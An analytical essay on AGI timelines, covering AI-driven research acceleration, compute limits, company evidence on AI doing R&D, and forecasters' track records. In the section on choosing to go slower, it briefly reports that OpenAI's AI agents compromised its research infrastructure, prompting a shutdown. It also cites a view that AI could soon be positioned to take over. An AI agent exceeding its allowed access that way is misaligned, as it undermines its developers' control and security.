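They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about 3x a year, so they set the return to research at 1. Each 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms (one natural-log unit) adds about 6.5 points to the index. By that measure, effective compute growing 10.7x a year should add about 15 points a year, which is about how fast the index has been rising.

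For G to exceed 1, each point on the index must therefore increase research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The actual figure is probably lower. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that AI made them four times as productive, whereas in early 2025 studies had found no clear benefit. The index rose 16 points in that time, so the gain per point was

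ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.087,

or about 9%. That gives a G of 0.56, and Cunningham and colleagues think even this is too high, because staff very likely overestimated the benefit.

But 9% is an average over more than a year. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain would be 17% per point, above the threshold. The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve 10x a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7%. Also reducing the 6.5 to match the index's actual rise would put it at about 11%. Their calculation makes self-sustaining acceleration unlikely over the period as a whole, but it doesn't show whether it began recently.

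AI can offset a slowdown in chips without reaching that threshold. An improvement in AI speeds up research, which produces a further improvement G times as large, then another G² times as large, and so on. If G is less than 1, these add up to 1/(1 − G) times the original improvement. In the long run, the growth of effective compute is multiplied by the same amount:

- With G at 0.2, the feedback makes growth 1.25 times as fast as outside inputs alone would.
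- With G at 0.6, it makes growth 2.5 times as fast.

If G rises from 0.2 to 0.6 while the growth of staff and chips halves, progress continues at its old pace. If G stays at 0.6, halving the growth of staff and chips still halves the pace of progress, even though AI is doing a great deal of research. AI can therefore compensate for a compute slowdown around 2030 only if its contribution keeps growing during those years.

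Ramez Naam thinks the feedback is much weaker. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that it would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, which puts G between 0.1 and 0.2. At those values, AI would make growth only 11% to 25% faster, too little to offset much of a serious slowdown.

People may not be able to settle this in time by looking at a graph of AI progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold and compares it to the reproduction number of an epidemic. Feedback can pass the threshold before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can be fast for other reasons while feedback is still below it.

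### Evidence from inside the companies

In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. It used internal work records, including Slack messages, to rate the work on an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

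The index measures how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the work goes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because AI also speeds up work that people lead, or smaller, because supervising AI takes time.

Anthropic's code output is another clue. In the second quarter of 2026, its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates that this makes each researcher more than twice as productive under every economic model he tried. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before, which is doubtful if AI writes longer programs. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. Human review of code has also become a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of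 its own code*.

In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small. METR also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

METR's October assessment of Anthropic is the strongest evidence that AI is now speeding up AI progress. METR found that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of that doubling. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7x, the figure that Lifland and colleagues used. Woodhouse reports in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that Anthropic has since acknowledged that its pace could be twice that of 2024 and 2025. But METR measured progress on Anthropic's internal capability index, using data that outsiders can't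 check.

The assessment goes against one of Naam's arguments, that AI progress shows no sign of accelerating. It also goes further than Todd, who thought earlier in 2026 that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough for a large acceleration (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). Naam's point that OpenAI's agents have become hardly more reliable on real research tasks is harder to dismiss.

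OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated research "intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. By mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour, but people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The 2028 goal depends on agents learning to do high-level planning, which made up a minimal share of what they wrote.

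### What more agents can't speed up

Automated researchers use computing power that could otherwise run experiments. In OpenAI's research organisation, someone at the 90th percentile of agent use consumes more than $7,000 of compute a day at customer prices, or about $1.8 million over a working year. The share of its research compute that goes to running coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink. If too few experiments are holding research back, running more agents on the same chips could slow it further.

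Economists have tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for experimental compute, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. They suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much more progress they would make with either twice the labour or twice the compute.

Time limits research even when chips are plentiful, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. If each experiment takes two weeks and builds on the one before, a company can complete 26 rounds a year, whether it has a hundred agents or a million. Large numbers of agents must also avoid duplicating one another's work and combine what they find. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard models of automated research leave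 out these constraints, because they assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion.

In Trammell's model, research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the supply of researchers or the technology for dividing up and combining their work. If that technology improves as fast as the supply of researchers, the usual predictions hold. If it improves more slowly, progress accelerates less or settles at a higher but steady rate. Nobody has measured which case applies. Trammell expects automation to bring a large one-time gain, because AI agents can share code and records immediately and so should be easier to coordinate than people. He still thinks automating research will probably produce an explosion in technology, and his argument is mainly a reason to doubt precise dates for that explosion.

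AI may also improve some parts of model training much more than others. Suppose training involves two processes that each take half the compute. If AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient and the other doesn't change, training as a whole becomes only about twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress speeds up until the parts that AI can't improve limit it.

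These spurts are most likely where computers can check the results. Noahpinion quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that AI research is similar to mathematics, where AI went from failing at arithmetic to solving a famous open problem within a few years. In both fields, a persistent system can find many improvements that people have missed. The comparison works well for making code run faster or tuning a training method, but it is weaker for deciding which new approach to pursue, because testing a new way of training a large model may take an enormous experiment, while a proof is easy to check.

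AI has become much better at carrying out research than at directing it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems could reproduce the results of about 20% of the published papers in one benchmark in 2024, and had practically solved the benchmark fifteen months later. The benchmark gives the AI the original code and data, so the hardest decisions have already been made. Toby Ord's doubts about automated research concern those decisions.

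### Choosing to go slower

The AI Futures forecasts cover only what is technically feasible, so they don't account for decisions to slow down. Developers made several such decisions in 2026. On 20 July, after finding that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

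In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most advanced model, because of its possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59%, but the amount assigned to other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the reduction. The restrictions mostly moved research to other models, so a rule that covers one model may delay that model much more than it delays AI progress overall.

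Even a complete halt in AI development could delay progress by less time than the halt lasts. Suppose every developer stopped training and research for a year while chip factories kept working. Afterwards, developers would have a year's worth of additional chips and would have missed only a year of better algorithms. At the measured rates, better algorithms account for 0.48 of the 1.03 orders of magnitude by which effective compute grows in a year, so the lasting delay would be about five and a half months. To delay progress by the full year, governments or companies would also have to stop the number of chips from growing.

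There is no agreement on anything so strict. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and an industry-wide slowdown. President Trump rejected new rules and called fears about AI a hoax, and the heads of OpenAI and Nvidia argued that companies would pace themselves, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Anthropic has also called for a mutually verifiable way to slow or pause development worldwide.

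In November, OpenAI proposed pacing development by how well models predict text after the first stage of training. This metric would miss gains from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason for longer. But a numerical limit is easier to agree on than a pause, and even loose limits would make the earliest AGI dates less likely.

### Predictions for 2027 to 2030

Whitfill and colleagues' model predicts rapid progress until about 2028, then a slowdown once spending stops multiplying. If compute grows half as fast, a horizon doubling time of 3.6 months becomes 7.2 months. Someone who expects AI to do more and more of the research would instead predict that horizons keep doubling at about the same rate even as spending growth slows.

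Others, including Lifland and colleagues, predict an acceleration well before then. Mowshowitz is less confident than they are of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a deliberate slowdown. He reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, wants a pause and thinks AI could be in a position to take over within six to twelve months.

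Earlier forecasters thought a large acceleration was unlikely. In a small study METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster an 8% chance, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029.

The last row of this table uses the 10^35 example again.

| | Compute sets the pace | AI research makes up for slower compute | AI research sustains its own acceleration |
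|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 and 2028 | Fast progress while spending grows | Fast progress, with AI doing a growing share of research | Progress speeds up every few months |
| 2029 and 2030 | Progress slows with spending | The pace holds as spending slows | Progress speeds up with little additional compute |
| Effective compute reaches 10^35 FLOP | 2034 to 2037 | About 2032 | 2029, if growth triples from 2028 |

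By the end of 2027, it should be fairly clear whether progress is accelerating as sharply as forecast in the last column. It will take longer to tell whether AI research can make up for slower growth in compute, because that growth has to slow first. If AI progress is still fast in 2028 and chip supply is still growing quickly, someone who expects a slowdown in 2029 will have little reason to change their mind.

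## Whether experts or trends have forecast better

Nobody can score an AGI forecast until AGI arrives or the forecast date passes without it. But the same people and methods have also predicted benchmark scores, training costs, revenue and task lengths, and many of those outcomes are now known. There is some reason to expect simple trends to forecast well. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* cites a long-term study of political forecasting in which experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. It adds that progress in fields such as computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been very regular over long periods, even though individual breakthroughs are unpredictable.

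### Eighteen months of AI progress

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares how well superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and Todd himself forecast the past 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were mostly the only ones who overestimated it, and not by much. Todd estimates that what they predicted would happen within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

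Many of the scores come from the LEAP panel, which Todd joined in August 2025.

| Question | Most of the panel | Todd | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | lower than Todd | 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | well below Todd | 23% | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
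| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% |
| Annualised AI revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters, OpenAI and Anthropic only) | $225 billion (all frontier companies) | $100 billion by July 2026 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |

The FrontierMath figure for 2025 agrees with Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which gives 40.7%. The 53% on LiveCodeBench Pro shows how wrong the panel was only if it comes from the set of problems that the question specified. The benchmark uses programming competition problems that vary greatly in difficulty, and its organisers add new ones over time, so a model can score far higher on one set than on another.

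Most of these questions were still open when Todd scored them, which biases the comparison toward finding forecasts too low. The record score could pass a forecast for the end of 2026 as early as April, but a forecast can't be shown to be too high until the year is over. Todd's own revenue forecast may yet prove too high. He and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, so they underestimated AI's capabilities more than its economic effects.

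The largest miss was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of them. Mathematicians have not yet validated it, and doing so could take several years. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

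Todd attributes his errors to how he read the trends. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also thought too much in percentage points. If a score doubles from 2% to 4%, steady exponential growth will later take it from 10% to 20% in the same amount of time, not from 10% to 12%. Both mistakes made him expect less progress than the recent trend implied.

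His ranking of company leaders is the least certain part, because their public remarks rarely include a probability or an exact test. Whoever scores the remarks has to choose which ones to count and what would make them true.

### The 2022 tournament

Forecasters made the same mistake in 2021, when the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of benchmark scores. Steinhardt (2022) reported in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* that progress on MATH, a set of mathematical problems, was much faster than they had predicted. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Metaculus and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated in his contests, and superforecasters underestimated progress the most. Machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, but superforecasters still underestimated progress.

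The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in 2022. They debated in teams for four months, with rewards both for accuracy and for arguments that made others more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of its 172 questions. This table shows the probabilities that forecasters gave to what actually happened in AI:

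| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about a thirtieth of what superforecasters expected and a sixtieth of what experts expected. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

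In the tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat either a rule that nothing would change or a rule that the current trend would continue. The median forecast was much more accurate, but still didn't beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage, though, because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The no-change rule would have done very badly on the AI benchmarks.

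The compute forecasts were worse than the benchmark forecasts. In October 2022 the median superforecaster expected the most expensive AI training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI had already spent $50 million training GPT-4 in 2022. It judges Cotra's forecast of a $1 billion run by 2025 a bit too aggressive and the superforecasters' figure much too conservative. By 2023 the measured price of computing was also outside the superforecasters' 90% interval, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

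Rose Hadshar, who analysed the tournament with the Forecasting Research Institute, quotes the teams' explanations. One team noticed that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data. Many had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article mentioned in the question, so they predicted future chip prices worse than those already achieved. The same team thought training costs had stayed at around $10 million for years. Extrapolating a trend from current data would have avoided the error about chip prices.

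Putting the superforecasters' compute forecasts into Cotra's model more than halved its probability of transformative AI by 2050. The tournament also asked directly about AGI, and the last two columns give the forecast chance that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that it exists.

| By | Cotra's model, 2020 | Same model, superforecasters' inputs | Superforecasters on AGI | All experts on AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
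| 2030 | 8% | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| 2050 | 46% | 20% | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| 2100 | 78% | 61% | 75% | 85% |

At most 15 experts answered the AGI question, and only five of them specialised in AI. The superforecasters' answers also varied with the definition. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 13% chance that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace all human labour or transform the economy as much. Hadshar reports that they gave only a 3.8% chance that AI would make the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year by then, whereas their own compute forecasts imply 35% in Cotra's model.

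Epoch AI's Direct Approach model gave a median of 2036 for transformative AI when its growth rates were taken from past trends. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the tournament's 90% intervals for growth in spending and algorithmic progress didn't overlap with Epoch's trend-based 80% intervals.

### People who already expected AGI soon

Some forecasters predicted benchmark results much more accurately. Epoch AI scored 421 people who had answered a survey about AI progress in 2025. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

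| At the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
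| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The survey's respondents were right about FrontierMath a year ahead. Todd later forecast a lower score for a date twelve months later, and most of the LEAP panel forecast lower still. But even the survey's respondents, who were probably more optimistic about AI progress than almost anyone, underestimated revenue by nearly half. Part of that error came from the survey, which gave them revenue figures that were several months old. Many then assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold.

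Within the group, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest, but were no more accurate. If anything, those who expected it later were slightly more accurate, though the difference could be due to chance.

### Grading the trend-followers

The best-documented record on the trend side is that of *AI 2027*, the scenario published in April 2025. The AI Futures Project has twice compared its predictions with events. It first found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August 2026 it raised this to between 70% and 90%. If the scenario places a milestone m months after publication and the real pace is p times as fast, the milestone arrives after

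m / p months.

A milestone predicted to take 20 months would take 31 months at 65% of the predicted pace, arriving in November 2027, or 27 months at 75%, arriving in July 2027. This is roughly how the forecasters got mid-2027 as one possible date for an Automated Coder.

The average pace hides errors in both directions. Todd notes that the scenario showed the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. AI's boost to coding is well behind the scenario, partly because the forecasters now think AI was helping programmers less in early 2025 than they had assumed. They consider public attention to AI their biggest error, since the survey they chose to measure it showed no rise. Their forecast of the gap between American and Chinese models was close, but China's government has not merged the country's AI projects, which the scenario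 predicted for mid-2026. They also doubt that leading companies are as secure against criminals and insiders as the scenario described.

The improvement from 65% to at least 70% may not be real, because the second grading dropped predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025 and compute in late 2025. A pace below 100% also doesn't mean that the forecasters' median estimates were too early. The scenario described the course they thought most likely, which is faster than the median in a distribution with a long late tail.

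Those medians have moved both earlier and later. Eli Lifland's date for full coding automation went from 2030 to mid-2032 and back to mid-2030 in about a year. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, many people moved their estimates later during 2025 because training models on problems with checkable answers did not seem to make them better at messier work, as they had hoped it would.

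Forecasts that move back and forth like this can still be unbiased. A forecaster who can predict that the next revision will be towards an earlier date should make that revision now. The forecasts in the AI Impacts surveys moved earlier all three times they changed, which looks more like bias. But this is only weak evidence, because three changes that were each equally likely to go either way would all move earlier one time in eight.

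Forecasters who extrapolate must also choose which trend to extend. METR's time horizons would grow fivefold over 18 months at their pre-2024 pace, but 32-fold at their pace since then. In early 2025, a careful forecaster could have defended either choice. Cotra's 2020 model also extrapolated trends, and its estimate of algorithmic progress was far off because she used a trend from the wrong kind of task.

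### How little has been tested

Superforecasters gave the four AI outcomes in the tournament probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If these probabilities were right and the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000, and seeing all four would be overwhelming evidence against the superforecasters. But all four outcomes depend on how fast language models improved after 2022. If they were as closely linked as possible, the chance would be 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. The chance implied by the forecasts is somewhere between these figures, and probably much nearer the second.

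The later tests have the same problem. METR's time horizon and scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro all rose as developers expanded reinforcement learning, so they are closer to one test of forecasting than to three. Anyone inclined to expect fast progress would have forecast these results well, whatever their reasons, but would have done badly on hydrogen and carbon capture.

Many forecasters have also graded their own forecasts, which requires judgement even when they try to be fair. Ajeya Cotra predicted in January that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. She later decided that this forecast had clearly failed, but when she looked more closely, she found the result more ambiguous, as she describes in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

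It is also unclear whether people who forecast benchmarks accurately will be accurate about AGI. Epoch AI says that Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree mainly about how much benchmark scores indicate about real work. They could forecast the same scores for every year up to 2030 and still expect AGI more than a decade apart, so no record of benchmark forecasts could show which of them is right about AGI. Revenue is a somewhat better test of this disagreement, and so far it has grown faster than either side tended to expect. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their views on long-run risks.

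One forecast about AGI itself will be scored in 2030. AI specialists gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. If he does, the result will favour the specialists, who gave it nine times the probability, but if he doesn't, it will barely favour the superforecasters, who gave that outcome 99% compared with the specialists' 91%.

### Too slow or too sure

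A forecaster's median can be biased, so that outcomes keep landing on the same side of it. Their tails can also be poorly calibrated, so that too many outcomes land outside the range they gave. Someone whose 80% intervals contain only half of the outcomes is overconfident, even if the misses fall equally on both sides.

The two mistakes call for different corrections. For example, a forecast made at the end of 2026 might have a tenth percentile of 2035, a median of 2044 and a ninetieth percentile of 2074. If the forecaster usually expects things to take 1.5 times as long as they do, dividing each wait by 1.5 moves the three dates to about 2032, 2038 and 2058. If the forecaster has no such bias but makes intervals too narrow, the tenth percentile should also move to perhaps 2032, but the median should stay at 2044 and the ninetieth percentile should move to 2090 or later.

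The record shows bias more clearly than it shows whether forecasters' intervals were too narrow. Superforecasters' medians for AI were repeatedly too low. Todd's intervals contained the outcome on three forecasts, and progress was faster than his intervals allowed on the other two. This is little evidence about his tails, because if those were 80% intervals and the questions were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss at least two out of five about a quarter of the time. The tournament's compute forecasts are stronger evidence of overconfidence, because the price of computing moved outside a 90% interval within about a year.

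### Mixing the two

A forecaster who finds both trends and experts somewhat credible can take a weighted average of the probabilities they give for each year:

F(t) = w × F_trend(t) + (1 − w) × F_panel(t),

where w is the weight on the trend forecast. The trend column below is an invented example. The panel column is LEAP's forecast of AGI, including the chance that it doesn't come this century, with probability spread evenly between the published points.

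| By the end of | Trend | Panel | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 2% | 3% |
| 2028 | 15% | 3% | 9% |
| 2030 | 30% | 6% | 18% |
| 2032 | 50% | 9% | 30% |
| 2035 | 65% | 14% | 39% |
| 2040 | 80% | 22% | 51% |
| 2050 | 90% | 40% | 65% |

The track record can only loosely inform how much weight to give the trend method and the panel. Suppose the trend method gave each of four outcomes twice the probability that the panel did. If the outcomes were independent, the weight on the trend method would rise from 1/2 to 16/17, or 94%. If all four reflect one surprise about the pace of AI, it would rise only to 2/3. It should rise even less if accuracy on benchmarks is a poor guide to accuracy on AGI.

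Different weights give these dates:

| Weight on the trend | Tenth percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2028 | 2032 |
| 75% | 2028 | 2035 |
| 50% | 2029 | 2040 |
| 25% | 2030 | 2049 |
| 0% | 2033 | 2057 |

Lowering the weight on the trend forecast from 75% to 25% delays the median by 14 years but the tenth percentile by only two, because nearly all of the mixture's probability in the early years comes from the trend forecast. If the panel gave those years no chance, an equal mixture would reach 10% when the trend forecast reached 20%, and a mixture with a quarter of its weight on the trend would reach 10% when the trend forecast reached 40%. A steeply rising forecast gets from 20% to 40% quickly, so the exact weight makes little difference to the early tail.

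Averaging the dates instead of the probabilities would give a tenth percentile of about 2031 and a median of about 2045. That hides the disagreement by treating a compromise as more likely than either view. Averaging the probabilities gives a wider spread because it allows for one side being right. The tenth percentile of this mixture always lies between those of the two forecasts, so it can't be later than 2033 however they are weighted.

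## A 2040 median with a 2035 tenth percentile

No well-known forecaster seems to have given AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2035 and a 50% chance by 2040. The 2040 median is unremarkable, since Toby Ord's is 2038 and Ajeya Cotra's was 2040 in 2022. But the five-year gap between the tenth percentile and the median is unusually short. The smallest gap in the ten older forecasts that Epoch AI tabulated is 14 years.

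### What the two dates imply

The following figures are arithmetic on the two dates, not anyone's published forecast. From the end of 2026 it is eight years to the start of 2035 and thirteen to the start of 2040. If the annual hazard is constant within each period, it is

1 − 0.9^(1/8) ≈ 1.3% until 2035, and

1 − (0.5/0.9)^(1/5) ≈ 11% from 2035 to 2040.

Counting to the ends of those years instead would lower the first figure to 1.2% and leave the second unchanged. Either way, the yearly chance of AGI rises more than eightfold around 2035.

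Nobody would expect a sudden jump on one New Year's Day, so a smooth curve is more realistic. A lognormal distribution is a common choice for waiting times. It treats a wait twice as long as the median as no more surprising than one half as long. In a lognormal distribution, the ninetieth percentile is as many times the median as the median is times the tenth percentile, so here it is

13 × (13/8) ≈ 21 years,

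or early 2048. The 80% interval is therefore about 13 years long.

| By the start of | Constant hazards (11% continues after 2040) | Lognormal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4% | less than 0.01% |
| 2032 | 6% | 0.6% |
| 2035 | 10% | 10% |
| 2036 | 20% | 17% |
| 2040 | 50% | 50% |
| 2050 | 85% | 93% |
| 2060 | 95% | 99% |

Both columns have a 2035 tenth percentile and a 2040 median, but they give very different probabilities of AGI in the next few years. Someone who quotes only those two dates might mean that AGI before 2030 is unlikely or that it is practically impossible.

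The forecaster could also have a fatter late tail than either column shows, but keeping the same two dates would then make the rest of the forecast narrower. Suppose they give a 20% chance that AGI doesn't come this century, and the other 80% is lognormal. Within that 80%, the central 80% interval runs only from late 2034 to late 2044.

A forecast this narrow also changes very little as time passes. If 2035 begins without AGI, the median on the lognormal curve moves only from the start of 2040 to the middle of that year. The forecaster would have learned almost nothing from the eight years before 2035, because they had already given a 90% chance that AGI wouldn't arrive in that time.

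### The same forecast in orders of magnitude

At the measured growth rate of 10.7x a year, effective compute would grow by 8.2 orders of magnitude by 2035 and by another 5.1 by 2040. The forecast gives a 10% chance that AGI arrives by 2035 and a further 40% chance that it arrives between 2035 and 2040. This works out to 1.2 percentage points per order of magnitude before 2035 and 7.8 between 2035 and 2040.

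At that rate of growth, the largest training runs at the end of 2026 are equivalent to about 10^30 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If compute alone decides the date, the forecast implies a 10% chance that 10^38 FLOP is enough for AGI and a 50% chance that 10^43 is. Cotra estimated that all of animal evolution took 10^41 FLOP. Hardly anyone would defend a median requirement a hundred times larger than that, so a person with this forecast must expect growth to slow or think that something other than compute is missing.

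Limits on money and chips make a slowdown plausible. If growth falls to 3x a year from 2030, effective compute grows by 5.5 orders of magnitude by 2035 and by another 2.4 by 2040. The median requirement is then about 10^38 FLOP, which is reasonable and matches Cotra's median for a brain-sized network that learns from feedback over months or years. But the forecast then has 1.8 percentage points of probability per order of magnitude before 2035 and 17 between 2035 and 2040. The slowdown raises the ratio between them from about six to about nine.

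So a slowdown in compute growth helps to justify the late median, but it makes the concentration of probability between 2035 and 2040 harder to defend. If compute matters, the yearly chance of AGI should be high while compute is growing quickly and lower afterwards. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) expects the yearly chance to fall sharply after this decade because he doesn't think training compute can keep growing at its recent pace past 2030. The 2035 and 2040 dates require the opposite pattern, with a low yearly chance while compute is growing quickly and a high one after that growth slows.

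AGI could be much more likely to arrive between 2035 and 2040 than before 2035 if automated research took off in the mid-2030s and made up for slower growth in chips. The forecaster would then have to explain why this takeoff is so unlikely to happen several years earlier, given that AI companies already report that AI does a large share of their research work.

### The best case for these dates

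These dates are easier to defend if AGI means AI that can do every cognitive job well enough to replace the human staff. Wiblin reports a rule of thumb from METR that when AI has a 50% success rate across a group of tasks, it always succeeds at about a third of them, sometimes succeeds at another third, and never succeeds at the rest. Repeated attempts can get the middle third done, but an employer still needs people for the tasks that AI never completes.

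Some of the missing abilities may also take a long time to develop. Patel's main example is learning on the job. He compares today's models to a series of saxophone students who each get one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes notes for the next one, who has to play from the notes alone. He doubts that anyone could learn this way, however good the notes become. In 2025 he gave 2032 as his median for AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Someone who accepts his argument but expects two or three more obstacles of that size could reasonably have a median of 2040.

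Wiblin lists other unknowns that could delay AGI. Current models may be unable to learn from few examples or have original insights, and existing training methods may not fix this. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much training on checkable tasks improves AI's performance on other work. If it helps very little, AI could become superhuman at programming while remaining mediocre at management.

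Forecasters also have good reason to distrust short trends. Wiblin calculates that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its rate from the first half of 2026, it would exceed the output of the world economy in early 2028. The growth was real, but extrapolating it for two years gives an absurd result. A forecaster who has seen several such trends slow may want to ignore any trend with only two years of data.

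These reasons support a late median, but the early tail needs a separate argument. The best argument is that AGI requires many separate steps. Suppose eight breakthroughs have to happen one after another, each with a constant chance of happening in any month and an average wait of 1.7 years. The time to AGI then has a tenth percentile of 7.9 years and a median of 13, which match the disputed dates almost exactly. If one or two breakthroughs come early, AGI doesn't arrive much sooner, because the other steps still take about as long as expected.

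Epoch AI's table contains a forecast with a similar shape for computer emulation of a human brain, with a tenth percentile of 2047 and a median of 2064. Emulation requires fast enough computers, a project that can pay for them, good enough brain scans and enough neuroscience to interpret the scans, so it arrives only when all four are in place. But Epoch AI warns that the model treats these requirements as independent when they probably aren't.

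The same problem affects the eight breakthroughs, because they all depend on the general pace of AI research. Suppose the forecaster thinks it equally likely that every step will take half as long as expected or that every step will take twice as long. The median only moves from 2040 to 2039, but the tenth percentile moves from 2035 to late 2031, and the chance of AGI before 2035 rises from 10% to 36%.

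An error of a factor of two is not extreme in this field. METR's October assessment found that Anthropic's pace had doubled within about a year. To keep the tenth percentile at 2035, the forecaster has to be confident about both the number of steps and how quickly researchers will take them, and nobody has good evidence on either.

### Objections from people who expect AGI sooner

Forecasts that a missing ability is ten years away have a poor recent record. Wiblin gives the example of the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and thought it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later he tried newer ones and said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. A forecaster who was certain of a ten-year wait in October would have had to abandon that view by the new year, although agents still fail at many tasks and Karpathy's first judgement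 may prove right about some of them.

The ten-year estimate also assumes that people do the research at roughly the current speed. At twice that speed, the same research would take five years. In a reply under Patel's essay, one of the people behind *AI 2027* agreed that learning on the job feels like something for 2032, but argued that it will arrive much sooner because AI will first automate coding and speed up the search for better algorithms.

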